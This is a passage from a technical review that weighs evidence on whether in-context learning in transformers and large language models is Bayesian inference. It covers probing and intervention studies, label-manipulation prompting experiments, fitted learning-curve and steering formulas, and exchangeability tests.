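Suppose the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits the favourite token with probability 0.6. An A as the latest token adds 0.267 to the probability of the state that favours A. An A one place earlier adds 0.55 times as much, because the state may have changed since. Summing these contributions after two As gives that state a probability of 0.747, close to the 0.735 from Bayes' rule. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.926, while Bayes' rule approaches 0.818. The sum overshoots because an A at a given position always adds the same amount, whereas under Bayes' rule an extra A has less effect once the state is probable.

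The trained networks followed these predictions closely. After the attention layer, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the true belief geometry and resembled the constrained one. The attention weights shrank by a factor of about 0.55 for each step back and hardly depended on which tokens had appeared. The feed-forward layer then transformed this fractal into the correct belief geometry, in a way that Piotrowski and colleagues couldn't fully describe.

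They also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If the process leaves its state often enough, the factor becomes negative, so a token's influence alternates in sign with distance. One head can't reproduce this because attention weights can't be negative. A network with one head learned an incomplete belief geometry and made worse predictions, while a network with two heads reached the predicted solution by using one head for the positive part and the other for the negative part.

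This is the strongest case that the Bayesian account can narrow the candidate circuits, because the researchers derived specific attention patterns from the process. But the derivation also depended heavily on the limits of attention, since unmodified Bayes' rule predicts the wrong shape after the attention layer. The sum also amounts to a count of recent tokens that gives older ones less weight. A forecaster who knew nothing of Bayes' rule could use such counts and choose the rate of decay that gave the lowest loss.

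The agreement was closest when the favourite token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. At 1/3 the tokens carry no information, and near that value each token is weak evidence. Exact updates are then nearly additive, so the sum approximates Bayes' rule well. With a probability of 0.85, the sum for a long run of As would reach 1.48, which can't be a probability. This may be why the networks depart from the sum as tokens become more informative.

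Piotrowski and colleagues describe the algorithm as constrained Bayesian belief updating, but a one-layer transformer computes the belief at each position from the tokens, without using the belief at the previous position. The network therefore computes a posterior without updating an earlier one, which satisfies only half of the mechanism claim. Deeper networks could pass a belief from one position to the next, but only for about as many steps as they have layers.

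### The shape of the prior and the use of depth

Raj and Reddy asked when several layers help a network infer a task. They assumed that examples can share only a limited amount of information in each layer, and compared networks with the same total limit across layers. A deep network can base each measurement of the task on the results of earlier ones, which is known as adaptive inference, whereas a one-layer network must make all its measurements at once.

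With a normal prior over regression weights, adaptive inference has no advantage, because the posterior variance depends on which measurements the network makes but not on their results. The network can therefore plan them all in advance. Raj and Reddy instead constructed a prior shaped like a branching tree. Each task is a path through the tree, and the sign of the weight at each branching point on the path shows which way the path goes next. With three levels there are seven branching points, but only the three on the path have nonzero weights. An adaptive strategy measures the first point, uses its sign to find the next, and needs three measurements in total. A fixed strategy needs seven if it measures each point separately. It can also measure the sum of all points on a level, but then it picks up noise from the points off the path.

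The trained networks behaved as this analysis suggests. On the normal prior, a deep network and two kinds of one-layer network had about the same loss. On a tree with eight levels, the deep network did better than the best fixed strategy that Raj and Reddy could find, while a one-layer network with feed-forward layers matched that strategy. The deep network still did worse than a simple adaptive strategy, and neither finite prompts nor a lack of capacity in the feed-forward layers explained the difference.

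Raj and Reddy also intervened on the computation. They ran the network on a prompt from one task, recorded the settings that determine what each layer measures, and inserted them while it processed a prompt from another task. The loss rose sharply when the two paths diverged near the top of the tree and the insertion began in an early layer, but hardly changed when the paths were similar or the insertion came late. Those settings therefore direct what later layers measure, as the adaptive account requires.

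These results suggest that the prior constrains the mechanism more than the ridge example implied, since changing the prior's shape changes whether depth is useful. But the predictions also depend on the assumed communication budget. Most of the experiments used an unusual network in which each head passes on a single number, although the advantage of depth and the insertion result also appeared in more conventional architectures. The intervention shows that the network adapts its measurements, but it could do this by following the sign of each result, without computing a posterior.

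Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to sort points into two classes from labelled examples. The best decision depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the point under one class divided by its probability under the other. In one task the classes had different means, so the logarithm of this ratio was a linear function of the point. In the other they had the same mean and different spreads, so the logarithm depended only on the point's squared distance from the centre.

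On the spread task, the network's accuracy was 83.0%, close to the 84.0% of an oracle that knew the true classes. Its outputs ranked the points in almost the same order as the true log ratio (rank correlation 0.98). On the task with different means, its accuracy was 78.3%, against 84.6% for the oracle. Even an exact Bayesian predictor, unlike the oracle, would have to estimate the class means from the examples, so part of the gap that Chaudhry and Gadkari treat as a failure to reach the optimum may be unavoidable.

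The two tasks also seemed to produce different circuits. In the task with different means, several first-layer heads already pushed toward the final decision, while in the task with different spreads, the decision became readable only in the last layer. This fits the idea that the statistic a task requires shapes the computation, but Chaudhry and Gadkari describe their evidence as correlational because they didn't intervene on the network.

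### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe shows that information is present in the activations. To show that the network uses it, researchers must change the activations and check whether the forecast changes as Bayes' rule predicts. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with the original Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues. They moved the activations along the directions a probe had identified to shift the decoded belief to a chosen target, then compared the resulting forecast with the correct one for that target.

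| Method for finding the directions | Decoding error | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares, as in the original study | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for the directions that best control the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decoded the beliefs best, but moving the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. Its plane was nearly perpendicular (89.8 degrees) to the one that controls the forecast. The ridge probe found a plane that controls the forecast, although it decoded the beliefs about 40 times less accurately.

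A regression probe can point along a direction that the network ignores, because it can give a large weight to a direction that hardly varies. In a regression on uncorrelated directions, each direction's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 5, which gives a weight of 0.1. Another has a covariance of 0.00001 and a variance of 0.000001, so its weight is 10. The probe then points almost entirely along the second direction. Ridge regression adds a constant to each variance. A constant of 0.001 reduces the second weight to about 0.01 and barely affects the first.

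So the Mess3 network does use a representation of the beliefs, though not the one the ordinary probe identified. But Emneby and colleagues intervened on the final activations, just before the network produces its output. At that point a change in the belief is also a change in the forecast, because the two are linear functions of each other in Mess3. Their experiment therefore shows where the network reads its forecast from, but not that the earlier layers compute a posterior.

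Other studies use more demanding processes or tests. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers that predict two interacting agents and represent a belief about each one in a separate part of the activations. It replaces a belief with one from a different sequence and compares the new forecast with the Bayesian forecast for the inserted belief. Partial replacements produce intermediate forecasts, which suggests that the network uses the representation in a graded way. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) further requires that a proposed set of internal states predict how the states follow one another on new sequences. Its comparison with an untrained transformer is a useful control because even random weights pass on some information about the prompt.

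Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They prompted the models with 20,000 tokens from each of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states for every pairing of model and process, explaining 83% to 99% of the variation at the best layer. Where the belief states contained more information than the next-token forecast, the probes recovered that as well.

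The models' forecasts alone gave much weaker evidence. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. The activations often contained enough information for better forecasts than the model made.

Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that their probes had identified. Inserting the correct belief left the forecasts about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The second result is evidence that the forecasts depend on this part of the activations. The first alone would show little, since changing an unused part would also leave the forecasts intact.

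This is good evidence that large models use something like a posterior over hidden states, at least on artificial processes like these 40, which the researchers chose because the models predict them well. But the main probes used only tokens after the first 15,000, when the models' predictions had stopped improving. By then a model has largely worked out which process generated the tokens, and the belief state tracks that process's current hidden state. The 2021 account concerns the earlier inference about which process, or concept, generated the prompt. Testing that inference would require decoding the probabilities of rival processes during the first few thousand tokens, while predictions are still improving, and altering them to see whether the predictions change accordingly.

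## Prompting experiments on language models: prediction or explanation after the fact

Researchers can't compare a commercial-scale language model's forecasts with an exact posterior predictive, because the model's prior is unknown. Instead, they alter the examples in its prompt and observe how its answers change. The best-known of these experiments, from 2022, had a surprising result that supporters of the Bayesian account explained only afterwards. How much this explanation supports the account depends on whether the account could also have explained the opposite result.

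### Why the order of events matters

Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a result from accommodating it, which means fitting an account to a result already known. *State of the field* cites the view that a scientist who lied about which she had done would be almost as dishonest as one who fabricated her data. That judgement makes sense only if accommodating a result supports an account less than predicting it does.

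The date of an experiment can't matter in itself, because a result fits an account equally well whichever came first. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) propose that accommodation, or building an account to fit known results, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. An overfitted account matches accidental features of the known data so closely that it predicts new data badly. On this view, accommodation does little harm if nothing in the account can be adjusted, but a great deal if its defenders can adjust it to fit almost any result.

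A flexible account gains less support from a result than an account that predicted it confidently. Suppose one account gives a result a probability of 0.9, and a more flexible one gives that result and its opposite 0.5 each. If the result occurs, the odds between them shift by a factor of 1.8 toward the first account. The odds also shift by a factor of 5 toward the flexible account over a third account that gave the result a probability of only 0.1. So explaining a result after the fact can provide some support, but only against rivals that gave it a lower probability. Treating the flexible account as if it had given the result a probability of 1 would overstate that support.

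### Random labels in the examples

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested how much the labels in a prompt's examples matter. A typical prompt contained 16 examples, each pairing an input, such as a sentence, with a label. A new input came after these examples. The researchers compared prompts with correct labels, prompts with labels drawn at random from the task's own set, and prompts with no examples, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets.

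The 12 models reported are six language models, each used with two methods. The direct method picks the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the input. The channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The language models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion.

Examples with correct labels clearly helped, and replacing those labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Scores fell by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They fell least, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, for MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on learning from examples. Scores hardly rose beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random.

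Min and colleagues then altered other parts of the examples on nine of the datasets, using MetaICL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

| Change to the examples | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Random sentences from news text replace the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| Random English words replace the labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, little change with the channel method |
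| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to having no examples, or worse |

They conclude that the examples help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how the two are laid out. Pairing each input with its correct label matters much less.

There are reasons to read the main result cautiously. With the direct method, three of the models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their scores. The effect of random labels also varied widely between datasets, and GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. GPT-3 and the largest of the other models were tested on only six of the 26 datasets. Random labels are also correct about half the time when a task has two labels.

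Prompts in which every label is wrong are a harder test. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points. Min and colleagues also report that Kim and colleagues (2022) found substantially lower classification scores with negated labels. So the pairing of inputs with labels matters for some models on some tasks.

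### A reading that fits either result

The Stanford AI Lab post offered a Bayesian interpretation of the experiment, in which the inputs, the set of labels, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels are all evidence about the latent concept. Random labels remove only the evidence from the pairing, so the posterior can still concentrate on the right concept, and the model can apply the pairing it learned in pretraining. Ordinary supervised learning would fail with random labels because it can learn only from the pairing.

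The same post adds that correct pairings "can still help", especially when the pairing is rare in pretraining data. The post doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the prompt provides, so it allows for either a small or a large drop in performance from random labels. A small drop would mean that the other evidence was enough, and a large one that it wasn't.

A calculation shows how easily the account can fit either outcome. Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and the prior allows three tasks. In the usual task, the label agrees with the review with probability r, which allows for careless labelling. In the flipped task, it disagrees with probability r. In the third, the label is a coin toss. The prior favours the usual task over each of the others by 1,000 to 1, and the reviews are equally probable under all three.

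| Value of r | Task favoured when 8 of the 16 labels are correct | Task favoured when all 16 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Coin toss, by 3.5 to 1 | Flipped, by 12,000 to 1 |
| 0.6 | Usual, by 720 to 1 | Usual, by 1.5 to 1 |

The odds are relative to the next most probable task. With r = 0.9, exact Bayesian inference treats half-correct labels as meaningless, and accuracy falls most of the way to chance. With r = 0.6, it ignores the labels and continues with the usual task. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested behaved roughly as predicted with r = 0.6. If accuracy had fallen instead, a defender of the Bayesian explanation could have cited the prediction for r = 0.9.

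Labelled reviews in real text are surely right more than 60% of the time, but a defender of the Bayesian account can adjust other quantities. A tempered posterior with r = 0.9 and η = 0.18, which discounts every example heavily, also favours the usual task in both columns, by about 230 to 1 and 1.8 to 1. So does an exact posterior if the prior for the other two tasks is low enough. The account would have yielded a real prediction if someone had estimated r and the prior from pretraining text and published the expected loss before the experiment.

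The result still gives some support to the Bayesian account over the idea that a model learns each task from its examples alone, but it gives more to the retrieval account. Reynolds and McDonell had argued in 2021 that examples serve to locate a task, which suggests that the examples' labels should matter little. Min and colleagues note that their result agrees with this argument.

The post takes the same approach to a finding by Razeghi and colleagues (2022), who gave GPT-J arithmetic and unit-conversion problems. The model was more accurate when the numbers and units in a problem occurred more often in its training text. According to the post, frequent terms give the model better evidence about the concept. But almost any account of learning, including plain memorization, implies that models do better on familiar material, so the finding doesn't favour one account over another.

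### Flipped labels and unnatural tasks

In an experiment by Rong (2021), GPT-3 had to label sports "animal", vegetables "sport", and so on. It learned these pairings almost perfectly from examples. This result is hard to explain with the retrieval account, since the training text almost certainly didn't contain such a task. It also conflicts with a suggestion by Min and colleagues that in-context learning may not work when the model hasn't already learned the pairing, although they acknowledged that synthetic tasks like Rong's may depend more on correct labels.

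The Stanford AI Lab post acknowledges that the experiment poses a problem. It suggests, as Xie and colleagues did for concepts missing from their training mixture, that the task may be a new combination of familiar parts, here the categories and the general operation of permuting labels. Like the wider prior that defenders need for the controlled tests on combined rules, this may be correct, but the post doesn't specify which combinations the model should be unable to learn.

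Three papers from 2023 examined labels more systematically. Wei and colleagues, in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels in the examples and found that small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large enough models followed the examples. Pan and colleagues, in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a familiar task from learning new pairings of inputs and labels. Models of all sizes could recognise familiar tasks, and more examples helped little. The ability to learn new pairings appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples. Kossen and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models' predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, and that models can learn new tasks but struggle to overcome their pretrained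 preferences completely.

These findings suggest that Min and colleagues' conclusion holds best for small models and familiar tasks. The table compares the evidence with what each account implies in its simplest form, before anyone adjusts it to fit the results. The simplest form of the gradient descent account starts without knowledge of the task.

| Test | Finding | Bayesian account, no stated prior | Retrieval | Gradient descent on the examples | Copying from similar examples |
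|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Small loss in most models | Small or large loss | Small loss | Large loss | Large loss |
| Flipped labels | Small models keep the usual labels, large ones follow the flip | Either | Usual labels | Flipped labels | Flipped labels |
| Unnatural pairings | GPT-3 learns them | Success only if the prior includes the pairing | Failure | Success | Success |
| Examples in a new order | Answers often change | No change if the examples are exchangeable | Not specified | No change if each step uses every example | Not specified |

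No simple rival account matches every row of the table. Retrieval explains the results for small models but not large ones, and learning from the examples alone does the opposite. The Bayesian account can match the first three rows, but only because its predictions there depend on the prior. It makes a fairly definite claim without a stated prior only in the last row, where order effects violate exchangeability.

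A Bayesian could explain the effect of model size whichever way it went. Large models follow flipped labels, and a Bayesian can say this is because they extract more evidence from each example. If they had kept to the usual labels, a Bayesian could have said that more training gives them stronger priors. Both hypotheses are reasonable, and they make opposite predictions. All of these models are also far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the size at which behaviour changes may be a poor guide to current systems.

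### A learning curve derived from Bayes' rule

An account has less room to adjust if its advocates derive a formula from it and compare the formula with rivals on data it hasn't seen. Arora and colleagues did this for the curve that relates the number of examples to the probability a model gives to the next correct one. They began with the identical updates described earlier and added a coefficient K for how efficiently the model learns from an example. For one demonstrated task against the alternatives, the formula is

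probability = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

where n is the number of examples, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior weights of the demonstrated task and its alternatives, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each gives to an example. In the earlier illustration, where the expected probability reached 0.89 after ten examples, a K of 0.5 would make ten examples count as five, and the probability would reach only 0.77.

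The three rival formulas describe how the log loss on the next example falls, without any reference to tasks or priors. With C, c, α and m as fitted numbers, they are

- power law: C × n^(−α) + c
- bounded power law: C × (1 + n/m)^(−α) + c
- logistic curve: C / (1 + (n/m)^(−α)) + c

Arora and colleagues first compared the formulas on small transformers they had trained on GINC, the synthetic mixture of five hidden Markov models from the 2021 work. For five tasks, the Bayesian formula has 16 adjustable parameters, the power law has 15 and the other two have 20 each. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the formula's probabilities and the network's, divided by the average probability.

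With the whole curve available for fitting, the four formulas did almost equally well. Their errors ranged from 0.0268 for the logistic curve to 0.0279 for the Bayesian formula, which came last. In a more demanding test, the researchers fitted each formula to the beginning of the curve and measured its error on the rest. Averaging their results over networks of 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers gives these errors:

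| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian formula is clearly ahead when only the first 5% of the curve is available. At 10% it no longer leads, and the power law does better on every network with 8 or more layers. The Bayesian formula's success is therefore narrow, but it comes in the case that is most useful in practice, predicting a long curve from very few examples.

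The lead also depends on which version of the formula is used. The full version has a separate probability for every pair of tasks, for a total of 31 parameters. Arora and colleagues tried two ways of reducing these to 16 by requiring some of the probabilities to be equal. In the 5% test, the version they adopted had an extrapolation error of 0.049, while the other had 0.060, hardly better than the power law's 0.062. The full version fitted complete curves better than either, with an error of 0.0269, but had the worst extrapolation error of all, 0.182. Although it is derived from Bayes' rule, the full version overfits in Hitchcock and Sober's sense, and its good fit to complete curves did not reveal this.

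The fitted values provide better evidence. The five hidden Markov models were equally common in the training data, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. They came closer to equality when each example in the prompt was longer. K also generally rose with example length, as it should if longer examples carry more information. Neither fact was built into the formula, so the fitted values could have contradicted them. A power law can't be checked this way because its parameters don't correspond to anything in the training data.

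### The same curve on large models

Arora and colleagues then fitted the formulas to seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on six datasets that ranged from reasoning questions to requests that safety training teaches models to refuse. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's small advantage over the Bayesian formula was. Every formula fitted the refusal dataset badly, with errors between 19% and 123% of the average probability.

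These comparisons used complete curves, so the extrapolation advantage has not been tested on large models. Because other formulas fit equally well, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

They also used the formula to study the effect of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the Bayesian account, post-training might change only the prior over tasks and leave the model's knowledge of each task intact. Enough examples in a prompt could then bring back a behaviour that post-training had suppressed. Anthropic's researchers and others had already seen this happen with very long prompts, so the return itself was not a new prediction.

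Two experiments on the small networks gave mixed support. In the first, the researchers trained the networks further on text from one of the five hidden Markov models. After enough training, the fitted prior moved abruptly to the favoured model, and this took longer in larger networks. But the fitted probabilities for the other four models changed too, so the networks' apparent knowledge of those tasks was altered. The second experiment used post-training that rewards a network for preferring one text over another. It changed the probabilities for all five tasks, including the favoured one, and all four formulas fitted worse as training went on.

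For a large model, Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had lower fitted priors for undesirable behaviour, but after enough examples its posterior approached the same ceiling. They take this as evidence that tuning changes only the prior, but other fitted values changed too. On three sets of personality questions, K was 2.4 to 4.2 times lower in the tuned model, while P₁, the fitted probability of an in-character answer, rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. In the formula, the evidence from each example is K times the logarithm of P₁/P₂, so a lower K and a higher P₁ could partly cancel out. If all of these numbers move together, the data can't show that only the prior has changed.

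### Prompting and steering in one equation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues took the idea of a changeable prior further by intervening on it. In activation steering, researchers find a direction in a model's activations that separates two kinds of behaviour, usually by subtracting the average activations for one kind from those for the other. They then add a multiple of this direction while the model runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes the prior odds of a concept and that examples in the prompt add evidence for it. Their formula is

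log odds of the concept = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples and b is the log prior odds without steering. The other three numbers set the effect of steering (a), the evidence from the first example (γ) and how quickly later examples lose value (α). With α = 0.5, the first example adds γ to the log odds and the hundredth adds only 0.05γ.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the concept becomes more probable than its opposite:

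N* = (−(a × m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For example, with b = −8, γ = 2, a = 2 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples without steering, 9 with m = 1 and 25 with m = −1. Small changes in steering or prompt length can therefore change behaviour suddenly near these thresholds.

The main experiments used five sets of yes-or-no personality questions. The answer in every prompt example fit a personality that the models rarely adopt by themselves. For each set and each model, Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of an in-character answer at every combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. They averaged over 100 random prompts per combination and fitted the four numbers to the 725 averages. To test the formula, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the four numbers to the remaining averages and predicted the ones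 they had left out.

| Model or task | Correlation between held-out predictions and measurements |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Traits that models adopt more readily | 0.87 |
| Sentiment classification with permuted labels | 0.96 |

The predicted and observed values of N* also correlated well, at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The last row of the table extends the result to a task in which three sentiment labels had exchanged meanings. The model learned the new pairing, but it needed many more examples than in the personality tests. This agrees with the evidence that models can overcome their usual associations, with the change described as a gradual accumulation of evidence against a strong prior.

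These results are strong mainly because a single value of a fits the data at every prompt length. If steering had changed how much each example counts, it would have had no effect with an empty prompt, and its effect on the log odds would have grown as examples accumulated. The formula doesn't allow for this and still fits, so the data support the claim that steering and examples have additive effects on the log odds.

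That claim doesn't require Bayes' rule. The formula is a logistic regression, the standard method for modelling a yes-or-no outcome, with m and N^(1−α) as its inputs. A statistician might have tried it first without assuming latent concepts. Bigelow and colleagues compared it with no other curve, although Arora and colleagues showed that alternatives can fit similarly well. Bigelow and colleagues also held out steering strengths but not tasks or models, so most of the held-out points lay between fitted ones, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' tests of their training formula.

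The behavioural data also do not fully determine what to call "prior" and what to call "evidence". Bayes' rule adds the two together in log odds, so a steering strength that adds 2 to the log odds could be described as a shift in the prior or as the effect of imaginary extra examples. Bigelow and colleagues call it a change in the prior because it acts on every prompt alike. This is a sensible convention, but their measurements of behaviour would be the same under the other description.

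Bigelow and colleagues took the discount on later examples, a further departure from Bayes' rule, from Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for training. Arora and colleagues used a constant K, so in their formula the log odds grow in proportion to the number of examples. Both formulas are called Bayesian, but four times as many examples bring four times the evidence in Arora and colleagues' formula and only twice the evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' formula with α = 0.5. Each formula predicts the shape of the curve, but an account that covers both does not.

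The formula also has limits. Steering beyond a certain strength pushed answers toward an even split between yes and no, even in long prompts. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages rather than individual prompts, and they compare this to findings that groups of people can behave optimally when individuals don't.

The formula's most interesting prediction is for prompts in which some examples disagree with the target concept. The derivation covers such prompts, although all the examples in the experiments used to fit the formula agreed with the concept. The evidence is then γ × N^(−α) times the number of examples that agree minus the number that disagree. With α = 0.5, a prompt with 24 examples that agree and 8 that disagree should have the same effect as a prompt with only 8 examples, all of which agree. A half-and-half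 prompt should have no effect, whatever its length. Researchers could calculate these effects from the values already fitted, then test them with the kind of mixed-label prompts that Min and colleagues used.

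## Coherence tests on language models: whether natural prompts have a definite latent task

Nobody has written down a prior for the text that commercial language models learn from, and it isn't clear what the list of tasks should contain. There is therefore no reference predictor for testing the fit claim on these models. Some researchers have instead tested properties that a Bayesian predictor must have whatever its prior.

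### What counts as the task in a prompt

Xie and colleagues define a concept precisely in their hidden Markov models, but the term is looser in real text, where one prompt can fit many tasks. For example, the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" could come from a set of short biographies, a list of nationalities or a list of countries of birth.

The choice of tasks can change the forecast. Einstein was born in Germany and died an American citizen. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and became French by marriage. Suppose one analyst lists a single task, "give the nationality", in which each person independently gets the original or the later nationality with equal probability. Her Bayesian forecast of "Polish" for Curie is 0.5, whichever nationality the prompt gives for Einstein. A second analyst lists two tasks, nationality at birth and nationality at death, and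 considers them equally likely beforehand. Under each task, the matching answer has probability 0.9 and the other has probability 0.1. If the prompt gives "German" for Einstein, the birth task becomes nine times as probable as the death task, and the forecast of "Polish" for Curie rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Both analysts apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first assumes that the answers are independent once the task is fixed, while the second allows them to share a convention. If the first analyst defined the task so that each answer could depend on the convention in earlier lines, the two forecasts would match, because redescribing the same source never changes its best predictor. How finely the tasks are divided therefore matters only when it adds an assumption about the text. In principle, we could test which assumption is right by counting what follows the prompt in the training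 text, but almost no long prompt occurs there often enough.

### The martingale property

When a prompt consists of exchangeable examples, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that a coherent predictor has an implied prior. Exchangeability is a property of the model's own forecasts, so researchers can test it without knowing that prior. Falck and colleagues test one of its consequences, the martingale property, which requires the model's forecast for the next item to equal its average forecast for any later item after the model samples the items in between.

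For coins, exchangeability implies that the next two tosses are equally likely to be heads. The second is heads if the pair comes up heads–heads or tails–heads. Exchangeability makes tails–heads as probable as heads–tails, so the probability that the second is heads equals the probability of heads–heads plus that of heads–tails, which is the probability that the first is heads.

The 2/3 and 1/3 coins illustrate the property. After a lead of one head, the forecast for heads is 5/9. If the model samples a toss from this forecast, the lead becomes two with probability 5/9, which raises the forecast to 3/5, or zero with probability 4/9, which lowers it to 1/2. The average forecast is still 5/9 × 3/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 5/9. The earlier forecaster, who gave heads 0.5 at first, then 0.9 after a head and 0.3 after a tail, drifts from 0.5 to an average of 0.6, even though a toss sampled from his own forecast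 gives him no new information about the coin. Falck and colleagues call such drift "introspective hallucinations".

Passing the martingale test proves less than failing it. A forecaster might start by giving heads a probability of 0.5, then after each toss move that probability a fifth of the way toward 1 for heads or 0 for tails. Under its own predictions, its expected next forecast always equals its current one, so the martingale property holds exactly. Yet it gives heads–tails–heads a probability of 0.096 and tails–heads–heads a probability of 0.104, because recent tosses count for more. Any prior over coins would give the two sequences the same probability.

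### The tests of 2024

Falck and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The prompts contained tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, or invented medical records listing fever and diagnosis for each patient. The coin and normal prompts stated that the data were independent and identically distributed. Each model then continued each list, usually 200 times.

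The first check compares the average of the first half of each continuation with the average of the second half. The second compares products of neighbouring values with products of values further apart, which should match because distance doesn't matter in an exchangeable sequence. For each check, the researchers computed the range of results that sampling noise alone would produce for a Bayesian predictor.

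| Data | Continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, 50 observed tosses | 25 tosses | Most models within the Bayesian range, GPT-4 outside it for biases 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin, 50 observed tosses | 100 tosses | More frequent departures |
| Normal with mean −1, 100 observed draws | 50 draws | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Medical records | 40 patients | Departures for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

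When the open models continued 100 tosses for another 1,000, their continuations drifted steadily toward 1. GPT-3.5 passed the martingale check on the normal data, but its samples varied too little. A Bayesian who accepts the stated variance of 1 must forecast with a variance slightly above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. GPT-3.5's samples had a variance of 0.711, with a 95% interval from 0.680 to 0.742.

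A third check measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks as it sees more tosses. The uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall and were the only models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), so Falck and colleagues suspect that this training made their behaviour less Bayesian. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences helped, but the model still failed some checks.

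Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in large language models is Bayesian. Their choice of prior hardly affects this conclusion. With 50 observed tosses, replacing a uniform prior with one that strongly favours tails changed the reference range by only about 0.0001. The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones, though, because occasional lapses add up. A model with a 1% chance of lapsing at each step has a 22% chance of lapsing at least once within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. For this reason, the researchers concentrate on short continuations and discard outlying ones. The results rule out exact Bayesian prediction for these models on these data, but a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how far the models are from it.

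### Positional encoding and the price of order

The main reply, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025), attributes the order effects to the positional encoding, which gives a transformer information about position. To test this, they trained small transformers on coin sequences and varied only the encoding. They then reordered the tosses in each prompt and compared the transformers' log loss with that of the Bayesian predictor for a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, the distribution from which the training coins' biases were drawn.

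| Positional encoding | Variance of the forecast across orders | Extra loss, average order (bits per toss) | Extra loss, worst order (bits per toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zero, apart from rounding | 0.00215 | 0.00805 |
| Learned | 0.00000012 | 0.00170 | 0.00491 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.00000002 | 0.00183 | 0.00655 |
| Rotary | 0.00000038 | 0.00192 | 0.00549 |
| ALiBi | 0.0000036 | 0.00210 | 0.00982 |

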